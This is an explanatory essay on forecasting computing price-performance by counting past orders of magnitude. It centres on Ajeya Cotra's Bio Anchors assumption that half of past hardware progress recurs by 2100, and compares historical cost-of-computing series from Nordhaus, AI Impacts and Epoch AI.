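# Projecting Long-Run Computing Progress from the Orders of Magnitude Already Gained

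## Price-performance, orders of magnitude and the outside view

The cost of a calculation has fallen for as long as electronic computers have existed, and people who plan or set policy decades ahead often want to know how much further it will fall. One way to estimate this is to count how many times the cost fell tenfold over some past period and assume that a certain fraction of those tenfold falls will happen again. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 forecast of when developers could afford to train AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. She assumed that there would be about half as many tenfold falls by 2100 as there had been in the previous sixty years. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide what to count and to explain why the past should be any guide to inventions that nobody has made yet.

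### What a dollar of computing buys

The amount of computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each one is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs each second, written FLOP/s. A chip that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (a hundred trillion operations a second) for one day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

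Price-performance is the computation a dollar buys. Forecasters quote it in two forms, and the more common is speed per dollar of purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides the peak speed of each graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work) by its price in 2024 dollars. It leaves out the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings.

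The other form is total FLOP per dollar, which requires further assumptions about how long the chip stays in service and how much of its peak speed the software uses. If a chip costs $10,000 and peaks at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it provides 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. If the owner runs it for three years at a third of its peak, each dollar of purchase price buys about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that cloud rental prices offer a shortcut, since an hour's rent already covers power and the owner's profit. While service life, utilisation and running costs hold steady, both forms grow at the same rate, and switching between them does little harm. If buyers start keeping their chips for longer, though, FLOP per dollar rises while FLOP/s per dollar does not change.

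### Factors of ten and straight lines

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of one million. Computing has gained so many that charts with a linear axis are nearly useless for showing its history. Twenty doublings, for example, multiply price-performance by about a million. On a linear axis, the last doubling fills the top half of the chart, while the first ten together take up about a thousandth of its height and look like a flat line along the bottom.

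On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and every doubling has the same height. If the doublings come at regular intervals, the points fall on a straight line, and a slowdown shows up as a bend.

The conversion between the two usual ways of quoting a rate follows directly. If price-performance starts at P₀ and doubles every D years, then after t years it is

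P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/D).

Taking logarithms to base ten, and using the fact that the logarithm of 2 is about 0.301, gives

log₁₀ P(t) = log₁₀ P₀ + (0.301/D) × t.

This is the equation of a straight line, and its slope is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year:

**OOM per year = 0.301 / D**

The doubling time, D, is the number of years price-performance takes to double, or equivalently the number of years the price of a fixed computation takes to halve. A doubling time of 2 years gives 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, or a tenfold gain every 6.6 years. A doubling time of 4 years gives 0.075 a year, or a tenfold gain every 13.3 years. Over fifty years, the faster rate yields 7.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 34 million, while the slower rate yields 3.8, a factor of about 6,000.

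Analysts estimate such rates by running the same algebra backwards. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) took the logarithm of each chip's specifications, fitted a straight line against time, and converted the slope into a doubling time. Analysts report the results in several forms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), for instance, gives a single recent rate for AI chips as growth of 1.49 times a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, and 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

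On a logarithmic scale, "half of past progress" means half of the orders of magnitude gained, because orders of magnitude add when factors multiply. If price-performance rose by twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion, then half of that progress is six orders of magnitude, which is a factor of a million (the square root of a trillion) rather than half a trillion.

### Why Moore's law is not price-performance

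Moore's law, though often used as a name for all of this, concerns only the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore was running research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to get the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but it also makes more of the chips defective. The best number in 1965 was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected that to continue for at least another decade, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He based this projection on just five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and in 1975 he lowered the future rate to a doubling every two years. In its usual modern form, the law is that the number of transistors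 (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years.

Adding transistors does not necessarily make a program run faster. Designers can use them for memory or extra processing cores, which speed up some programs but not others. Heim notes that the speed of ordinary processors kept pace with Moore's law until about 2005 and then fell behind.

The gap can also be in the other direction. In a 2024 talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally broke down a roughly 5,000-fold increase over twelve years in how fast a single NVIDIA chip can run a trained AI model. His factors are below, with their equivalents in orders of magnitude.

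| Source of the gain | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 | 1.5 |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Finer manufacturing process | 3 | 0.5 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 0.3 |
| Larger chip area | 2 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 4,800 | 3.7 |

Process and chip area, the rows closest to what Moore was counting, together account for a factor of six. Chip design accounts for much of the rest. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction uses about 30 picojoules, while the arithmetic in a simple instruction uses 1.5. A single instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers spreads that overhead over far more arithmetic.

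The largest row is also the most debatable. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so a 4-bit operation is not equivalent to a 32-bit one, and a trend that starts with one and ends with the other partly measures the change in precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise NVIDIA's popular growth figures for this reason. They observe that halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, but that designers cannot keep halving it, and that mixing precisions yields nearly double the rate of progress that they find. The rate also depends on which precision is held fixed. In their data for NVIDIA's datacenter chips, speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits, but took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double at 64 bits, which scientific computing needs and AI mostly does not. A partial remedy is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits in each, as Epoch AI does in its analysis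 of chip performance per dollar, so that doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as progress.

By that analysis, NVIDIA's recent GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 of 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar has risen about 37-fold. Performance per dollar can also rise without any change to the chip. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for NVIDIA's H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a dollar spent on an H100 bought about 25% more performance at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023.

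### Forecasting from the outside

The standard way to project price-performance into the future is trend extrapolation, which Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, describe as fitting a curve to past data and extending it. They add that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. A straight line on a logarithmic chart may be good enough over five or ten years, but over eighty the forecaster has to decide whether the line continues, bends or stops, and the existing data may fit all three about equally well.

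The obvious way to forecast computing progress is to study its causes, such as how small transistors can get, what the next factories will cost, and which new designs are in the laboratory. This is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case. An outside view leaves out most of those details and is based on how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out.

The distinction comes from work on planning by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, they described and named the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their projects will take even when they have often seen earlier projects run late. In their example, a building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, bad weather or other mishaps. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there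 are ten independent ones, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. A planner who dismisses each mishap as improbable will therefore be too optimistic. Kahneman and Tversky advised asking how long such projects usually take, which doesn't require predicting what will go wrong.

Kahneman learned this at first hand on a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making, as he recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*. The members privately guessed that they would need about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable groups had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, though he had just made an optimistic guess himself without using that knowledge. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of that comparison a fluke, and claims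 only that the outside view, with a well-chosen reference class, shows roughly where the answer lies.

Long-range hardware forecasters use the outside view because nobody can list the inventions of the next fifty years. The inside view is workable for a ten-year forecast. When Moore extended his line to 1975, he also checked that 65,000 components would fit on a wafer, that manufacturers could make them with few enough defects, and that the heat could escape. He offered no such checks beyond ten years, and called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain". The dominant technology has itself changed several times, from mechanical calculators through relays and vacuum tubes to transistors and integrated circuits, and an engineer could not have worked out the later steps from even a complete knowledge of relays. The inside view can fail even over twelve years. Someone who forecast AI chips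 in 2012 from manufacturing improvements alone would have foreseen a factor of three in Dally's table and missed the other three orders of magnitude.

The analogy with late buildings is imperfect. A planner who lists only foreseeable events leaves out trouble, so the inside view of a project errs towards optimism. A hardware forecaster who does the same leaves out unknown inventions as well as unknown obstacles, and it is not obvious which omission is larger. The reference class is also much smaller, because the history of computing happened only once, whereas a publisher can look up the sales of thousands of novels. Kahneman and Tversky noted that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data on outcomes, and suggested starting from the present distribution and adjusting it for the long-run trend. They also warned of a trade-off in choosing a class, since a broad one supplies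 more cases but a narrow one supplies closer matches. For computing, the candidates range from all technologies that ever improved steadily, through computers since the 1940s, to GPUs since about 2006.

Counting orders of magnitude is an outside view whose reference class is usually an earlier period of computing. The forecaster measures how many orders of magnitude price-performance gained over a past period, and assumes that a stated fraction of them will be gained again over a stated future period. This requires choosing the measure, the past period, the fraction and the future period. These choices interact, and the fraction alone doesn't determine the rate of progress. A gain of twelve orders of magnitude in sixty years averages 0.2 a year, a doubling time of 1.5 years. Half of that gain, spread over the following eighty years, averages 0.075 a year, which is well under half the earlier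 rate and a doubling time of 4 years.

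## The forecast that half of past progress would recur

Cotra assumed that price-performance would grow at a steady and fairly fast rate for about fifty years and then level off, rather than spreading her six orders of magnitude evenly over the century. Her forecast therefore needs one assumption about the speed of growth and another about the total, and "half of past progress" covers only the total. She made the forecast as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk. It wanted to know how soon there might be AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, which it called transformative AI (TAI). Cotra released the report for comment in 2020, in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

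### Three inputs

The hardware forecast covers 2025 to 2100 and rests on three numbers:

- A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025.
- The price of a fixed computation halves every 2.5 years, a compromise between a slower recent trend and a faster older one.
- Price-performance never rises above a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar.

The first number is total FLOP per dollar. Cotra started from NVIDIA's V100, which rented for about $1 an hour, and assumed training software would achieve a third of its peak speed. The V100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. An hour at a third of that comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, close to the 10¹⁷ per dollar she used for 2020. Halving the price twice by 2025 raises this to 4 × 10¹⁷.

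In Heim's summary of the model in *Transformative AI and Compute*, price-performance reaches a ceiling by 2100 after six more orders of magnitude of progress, half as many as computing gained between the 1960s and the 2020s. Cotra gave slightly different dates in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, with twelve orders of magnitude in the last 75 years and about six more in the next 80. Both versions project half of past progress, but Cotra's dates imply a past doubling time of 1.9 years rather than the 1.5 years implied by Heim's.

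Filan asked Cotra how anyone could know when such a curve will flatten. While growth is still exponential, the data contain very little information about when it will stop. Cotra thought that hardware progress was probably slowing, but that other techniques, such as computing with light, might keep hardware improving. She "just assumed, or guessed" that the coming decades would bring half as much progress as the past ones. So she chose the figure of half by weighing these two considerations and did not estimate it from the historical record.

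### The arithmetic

The room between the 2025 value and the ceiling is

log₁₀(10²⁴ / 4 × 10¹⁷) = log₁₀(2.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.4 orders of magnitude.

This is about 21 doublings. At 2.5 years each, they take about 53 years, so price-performance reaches the ceiling around 2078. Without the ceiling, there would be 30 doublings, or 9 orders of magnitude, in the 75 years to 2100. The table shows both versions, and its last column gives the price of 10³⁰ FLOP with the ceiling in place.

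| Year | FLOP per dollar, with ceiling | Orders of magnitude since 2025 | FLOP per dollar, no ceiling | Price of 10³⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 0 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $2.5 trillion |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $39 billion |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | $2.4 billion |
| 2060 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 4.2 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | $150 million |
| 2078 | 10²⁴ | 6.4 | 10²⁴ | $1 million |
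| 2100 | 10²⁴ | 6.4 | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | $1 million |

The ceiling doesn't affect the forecast until the late 2070s. The 2.5-year doubling time is compatible with any total up to nine orders of magnitude, and price-performance could reach Cotra's total much later than 2078. If the same 6.4 orders of magnitude were spread evenly to 2100, price-performance would double every 3.5 years, and a dollar in 2050 would buy less than a seventh as much computing as in her forecast.

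Even the total of six orders of magnitude is approximate. It is 6.4 counted from 2025 but seven counted from the 10¹⁷ of 2020, and seven is closer to 60% of twelve than to half. The difference hardly matters for a guess this rough, but "half" has no exact value until the forecaster names a starting year.

The straight line that stops dead in 2078 is a simplification. Cotra used a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then tapers towards a maximum. The simplest curve of this kind, with a ceiling C, a starting value P₀ and an initial doubling time D, is

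P(t) = C / (1 + (C/P₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/D)).

With her inputs, this curve stays within 3% of the straight line until 2065. It reaches half the ceiling in 2078 and 90% of the ceiling about eight years later. On a logarithmic chart covering six orders of magnitude, the bend looks almost like a sharp corner.

### A check from the bottom up

Cotra supplemented the outside view with an appendix in which she multiplied together the improvements she could foresee for silicon chips, to see whether growth at roughly her assumed rate was possible for a while. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the factors, which combine to about a 144-fold improvement over some twenty years.

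| Source of the gain | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 | 0.8 |
| Chip makers spread research costs over longer product cycles | 2 | 0.3 |
| Buyers keep each chip for longer | 2 | 0.3 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and finer optimisation | 2 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 144 | 2.2 |

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament, quotes the report's explanation of the two parts of the factor of six. Moving data around, rather than doing arithmetic on it, accounted for roughly 70–80% of the cost of a GPU. Cotra thought designs with more memory close to the arithmetic units could cut the total cost by a factor of about three. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would give another factor of two.

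Both parts are open to question. If communication uses 70–80% of the resources and arithmetic uses the rest, reducing communication's use to match arithmetic's cuts the total by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.5. A threefold cut requires communication to use much less than arithmetic, unless arithmetic's use also falls. The gain from switching to 8 bits disappears if the forecaster adjusts for precision, which lowers the total gain to 72-fold.

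The three factors of two at the bottom of the list are economic. A chip maker that releases a new design every two years has to recover its research costs in that time. If its designs stayed competitive for longer, it could charge less for each chip, and competition should force it to. Buyers also gain, because a chip that takes longer to become obsolete performs more FLOP for the same purchase price. The last factor covers the remaining savings as manufacturers concentrate on making a settled design more cheaply, until electricity costs more than the chip.

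Heim concludes from this that hardware will first get better and then get cheaper, so a slowdown in chip technology would not immediately stop the fall in prices. That seems right, but two of the twofold gains come only if the technology slows down. They also cannot recur indefinitely, because an owner who has doubled a chip's working life from, say, three years to six will not easily keep doubling it.

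A 144-fold gain over twenty years is a doubling every 2.8 years. Cotra's rate would give a 256-fold gain over the same period, so the check roughly supports that rate, though it perhaps suggests slightly slower progress. It gives far less support to the total gain forecast. Starting from 10¹⁷ in 2020, the listed improvements raise price-performance to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, which leaves 4.8 of the seven orders of magnitude between the 2020 level and the ceiling without an identified source.

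For those she was counting on inventions. She allowed for unforeseen improvements to silicon and for a move to another kind of hardware. At least some companies were already working on optical computing. She said she would bet, in a passage Hadshar quotes, that "effective FLOP per dollar will eventually move past the plateau", possibly by several orders of magnitude. She thought three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing (which saves energy by not erasing information) and quantum computing were more distant. She gave no factor of improvement for any of these. The forecast is thus an inside view for about its first twenty years and an outside view, based on the guess of one half, after that.

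Her own confidence fell at about the same point, as she wrote that the forecast felt most solid until about 2040 and "substantially more murky and likely incorrect" after that. She also thought the hardware figures were the least robust in the report, meaning the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", although other quantities were far more uncertain in absolute terms. Semiconductor professionals regularly publish detailed forecasts of cost and efficiency, but she had read none of them and had interviewed no hardware experts. She expected that a single conversation with one could easily change her mind.

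A year later, she told Filan that her forecast of algorithmic progress was probably her worst, apart from the one for the computation required, because so little research on it existed. This differs in emphasis from her earlier remark, which was about how much she had left unread, but the two are compatible. She also said that she would be very excited to see someone work out where, when and why hardware progress will run out.

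### From price-performance to a date

Cotra made the hardware forecast as part of a larger model, usually called Bio Anchors. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, she spent most of her time estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and relatively little on hardware prices, algorithms and spending.

To estimate the computation required, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to the model, she treated the human brain as a "proof of concept". Some amount of computation went into producing a general intelligence once, so a similar amount might do so again. What counts as that computation is disputable, and she used six hypotheses, or anchors:

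- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up. At her central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thirty years come to about 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Three neural-network anchors give the cost of training a model somewhat larger than the brain. They run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending mainly on how long the model has to act before it finds out whether it succeeded.
- The genome anchor is the cost of training a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
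- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors, back to the first animals with neurons.

Cotra weighted the six and combined them into one probability distribution, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude. On the other side of the comparison is the computation that a developer could afford in year Y:

**E(Y) = P(Y) × S(Y) × A(Y)**

Here P is price-performance in FLOP per dollar, S is the dollars somebody would spend on a single training run, and A is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the computation needed since 2020. The share of the distribution below E(Y) is roughly the probability that a transformative model is affordable by year Y. Cotra also assigned a probability to none of the anchors being enough, starting at 10% in 2020 and falling to 3% by 2100.

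She assumed that spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040. It would eventually reach 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a limit she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and then grow only as fast as GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a total reduction of between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

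In 2040, then, a dollar buys 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a developer who spends 10¹¹ dollars gets 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms have halved the compute requirement every three years since 2020, each operation achieves as much as about a hundred did in 2020, and the effective total is about 2.6 × 10³² FLOP. That is far more than the lifetime anchor requires and somewhat more than the lowest neural-network anchor, but more than five orders of magnitude less than the highest.

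Hardware price-performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency multiply together, so a tenfold gain in price-performance brings the date forward as much as a tenfold rise in spending. Until 2040, hardware contributes about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, spending 0.13 and algorithms around 0.10. Once spending grows only with GDP, which Cotra put at 3% a year, it adds just over 0.01. Hardware then provides about half of the growth until it reaches its own limit.

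The ceiling has little influence on the median, however. Cotra told Filan that her results depended more on the rate of progress than on the caps, which take effect only after about 2060. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which is no longer plausible according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Raising the ceiling would add probability late in the century but barely change it before 2050.

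### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra raised the starting value for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, for three reasons that Hadshar quotes. First, the V100 was already becoming outdated by 2020, and its successor, the A100, was two to three times as powerful per dollar. The A100 came out just after she finished the report. Second, large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used. Third, developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed, while she had assumed a third.

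Taking 2.5 for each of the first two and 1.5 for the third gives a factor of 9.4, which raises the old starting value to about 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Cotra treated this as a one-time correction and kept the halving time at 2.5 years, so the whole curve moves about eight years earlier.

If the ceiling stays at 10²⁴, the remaining growth falls from 6.4 to 5.4 orders of magnitude, or 18 doublings, and price-performance now reaches the ceiling around 2070. To keep the original 6.4, Cotra would have to raise the ceiling to about 10²⁵. A forecaster who says that half of past progress will recur has to decide whether that means a final level of price-performance or an amount of further growth, because the two give different forecasts once the starting point is corrected.

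The ceiling should arguably be raised here, because only the first of the three reasons concerns better hardware. Bulk discounts and fuller use of each chip account for a factor of 3.75, or almost 0.6 of an order of magnitude, and neither is part of the history of computing technology on which Cotra based her forecast that half of past progress would recur. If the ceiling stays fixed, they reduce the amount of progress she had allowed for future inventions.

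## How many orders of magnitude the record contains

Cotra's guess of one half applies to a past gain of about twelve orders of magnitude, but published measurements imply gains over sixty years ranging from fewer than eight orders of magnitude to fifteen. The amount of future progress implied by "half" is therefore uncertain too.

### The long series

The longest record is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which compares recent progress in computers with progress in the age of adding machines. The paper collects prices and speeds for 253 devices and measures their power relative to manual calculation. One unit is the power of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in eighty. Because no single task suits every machine, Nordhaus linked several measures into one series: addition time for the early calculators, formulas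 that combine arithmetic speed with memory for the first few decades of computers, and standard test programs after that.

His abstract puts the improvement over manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, or 12.2 to 13.9 orders of magnitude. Most of that range comes from measuring different things. In his main table, raw speed rose about 2-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, computation per inflation-adjusted dollar rose 7-trillion-fold, and computation per hour's wages rose 73-trillion-fold. Only computation per dollar is price-performance in Cotra's sense, and it rose by 12.9 orders of magnitude.

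Errors could accumulate in an index that chains measures across so many orders of magnitude, so Nordhaus tested it. A colleague timed a Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, and by those timings it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil. The chained index had given 410 billion, a difference of less than a tenth of an order of magnitude.

Nearly all of the gain came after the Second World War. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Nordhaus's statistical test placed the break in the trend at 1944, though it could not rule out the years on either side. His data from before 1945 are rough, and estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three, but this hardly affects the total because so little of the progress came in that period.

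Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the series to 2022. They matched test scores for central processing units (CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers) to chip prices, and treated GPUs separately. Both papers report growth in "percent", but Nordhaus's percentages are natural logarithms and Coyle and Hampton's are base-ten logarithms, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The table converts both to orders of magnitude.

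| Period | Hardware | Orders of magnitude a year | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 0.09 | 11 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 0.09 | 11 |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 0.14 | 7.0 |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 0.01 | 71 |
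| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 0.08 | 12 |

The CPU figures average four tests that gave different results. After 2015, CPUs still improved by 0.05 orders of magnitude a year on a test of handling many integer tasks at once, but the cost of computation rose on a test of how fast they finish a single floating-point task.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compiled another long series in 2008 from a large list of CPU prices. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, gives their results in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compares the long series. Millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9). FLOP/s per dollar, measured on a standard test, took 7.7 years to rise tenfold (6.5 to 9.2). The intervals don't overlap, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom found that floating-point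 speed grows as the 0.89th power of instruction speed, but that would only lengthen 5.6 years to 6.3. The rest of the gap is presumably due to which machines had a floating-point score.

AI Impacts estimates that price-performance rose tenfold about every four years over the quarter century to 2015. It also cites an extended series by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, which shows a gain of 14.2 orders of magnitude in the 74 years from 1940, or one every 5.2 years. A Wikipedia list it cites shows 14 in 54 years, but AI Impacts distrusted this list, which had only two entries from before 1990. Nordhaus's estimate and the Muehlhauser and Rieber series both give about five years per tenfold gain. Both rely heavily on data compiled by the roboticist Hans Moravec, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used independent data.

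### The graphics chip series

Shorter series begin when GPUs became usable for general computation. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) looked at the cheapest available computation and found much slower progress, with a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years based on chip specifications and every 12 years based on the Passmark test.

In *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* (Grace, 2017), AI Impacts' founder describes conflicting price-performance figures in which each correction led to more confusion. She suggests that long-run charts can tolerate individual points that are wrong by three orders of magnitude, since the whole trend covers ten or fifteen, but that errors that large would hide half an order of magnitude of recent progress. AI Impacts also warned that it had searched for mistakes whenever a result looked unbelievable, so the remaining errors probably favoured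 results it found believable.

Epoch AI later assembled a larger dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. A line fitted to all of them gives a price-performance doubling time of 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or a tenfold gain every 8.2 years. AI Impacts had found slower progress, but it measured different chips. When Epoch AI kept only the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time lengthened to 2.95 years and the tenfold time to 9.8, close to the fast end of AI Impacts' range.

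For 26 GPUs that researchers used to train notable AI models, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch AI doubted that this showed faster technological progress. The laboratories were probably spending more on better chips over time, which would shorten the doubling time by itself.

### What half comes to

The next table applies each rate to a sixty-year period and halves the result. The GPU series cover far less than sixty years, so their rows show hypothetical past progress at those rates rather than measured progress.

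| Series | Years per tenfold gain | Orders of magnitude in 60 years | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, quarter century to 2015 | 4 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Nordhaus, 1945–2006 | 4.9 | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 1940–2014 | 5.2 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS per dollar | 5.6 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP/s per dollar | 7.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
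| AI Impacts, GPUs to 2017 | 10–16 | 3.8–6 | 1.9–3 |

Half of the record is therefore 7.5 orders of magnitude if computing improved tenfold every four years, 5.4 if it did so every 5.6 years, and 3.9 if every 7.7 years. The largest of these gains is about 4,000 times the smallest. A forecaster who expects a quarter of the fastest record to recur predicts nearly the same gain as one who expects half of the Sandberg and Bostrom floating-point record to recur, although they appear to disagree.

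These rows do not deserve equal weight. Getting fifteen orders of magnitude requires extrapolating the fastest quarter century on record to sixty years, and only the doubtful Wikipedia list supports it. The series that actually cover about six decades give roughly eight to twelve. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 7.8 is especially relevant because it measures FLOP per dollar, the unit Cotra used in her forecast, but their data end before 2008, before AI computation moved to GPUs.

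### What else moves the count

The choice of dates matters as much as the choice of series. Starting Nordhaus's record in 1850 instead of 1945 adds 95 years but less than half an order of magnitude, which lowers the average rate from 0.20 orders of magnitude a year to 0.08. This difference matters only to a forecaster who assumes the future will repeat the record's pace as well as its total.

Cotra's figure of twelve orders of magnitude shows how much the total depends on the years counted. Adding up the decade rates above for 1960 to 2020 gives 10.3 orders of magnitude if the rates after 2005 are for CPUs, and 11.1 if they are for GPUs. For the 75 years from 1945, the totals are 13.2 and 14.0. Twelve is therefore a little high for sixty years and a little low for 75, the two periods to which Heim and Cotra applied it. These totals are rough. They combine series that measure different things,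 and because they add up growth rates, they leave out any one-time gain when buyers moved from CPUs to GPUs. By 2017 AI Impacts found GPUs substantially cheaper per operation, so that gain may have been considerable.

US consumer prices rose roughly ninefold between 1960 and 2020, so a count in the dollars of the day would show about 0.9 orders of magnitude less gain than a count in constant dollars. Our World in Data debated which index to use for its AI series and chose the US consumer price index because no index tracks the prices of AI goods and services. Adjusting by consumer prices shows what else the money could have bought. Nordhaus's alternative, comparing the cost of computing with wages, adds a further order of magnitude over his whole period because wages rose faster than prices.

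The official price index for computers gives far fewer orders of magnitude. Nordhaus reports that it fell by 23% a year relative to other prices between 1969 and 2004, while his own measure fell by about 51%. Over 35 years, those rates amount to 3.5 and 7.7 orders of magnitude. They differ partly because a computer contains much besides computing power. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor, and the box, disk drives and software were not getting cheaper nearly as fast.

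Number precision can change the count even for a single chip. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 performs about 83 trillion general-purpose operations a second. Its specialised matrix units reach 1,321 trillion with 8-bit numbers, if half of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. The difference is a factor of 16, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which could be mistaken for progress. AI Impacts found no progress over five years in 64-bit arithmetic per dollar, probably because designers had stopped caring about it. Epoch AI found little difference between its 16-bit and 32-bit trends, with doubling times of 2.30 and 2.46 years, but it had 16-bit figures for only 91 GPUs.

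The remaining choice is whether to use purchase or rental prices. AI Impacts estimated that cloud computing in 2015 cost around a hundred times as much as other forms of computing, so switching from purchase to rental prices then would have removed two orders of magnitude from the record. The difference has since become much smaller for AI chips. Renting an H100 continuously for three years at an October 2026 rate of $2.74 an hour costs about $72,000, nearly three times the chip's 2025 purchase price, and some of that pays for electricity and buildings.

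The seller's profit also distorts purchase prices. A forecaster who posts on LessWrong as romeo expects NVIDIA's shrinking margin to give a one-time fourfold increase in performance per dollar by 2045, if nobody has built human-level AI by then. That would be 0.6 of an order of magnitude, a tenth of Cotra's six, without any improvement in the chips.

### The recent trend against the long one

Since the pace varied so much, a forecaster has to decide which stretch of the record is the best guide. Cotra knew of a slow recent trend, with a doubling time of 3 to 4 years between 2008 and 2018, and a faster older one of 1 to 2 years under Moore's law. She chose 2.5 years for three reasons, which *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* quotes:

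- The recent trend is probably more informative than older data, other things being equal, and fairly likely reflects diminishing returns in chip manufacturing.
- The faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change of hardware. She did not think it made sense to project a single slow decade over a period several times as long.
- A technical adviser had told her that NVIDIA's new A100 was substantially more powerful than the V100, which fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5.

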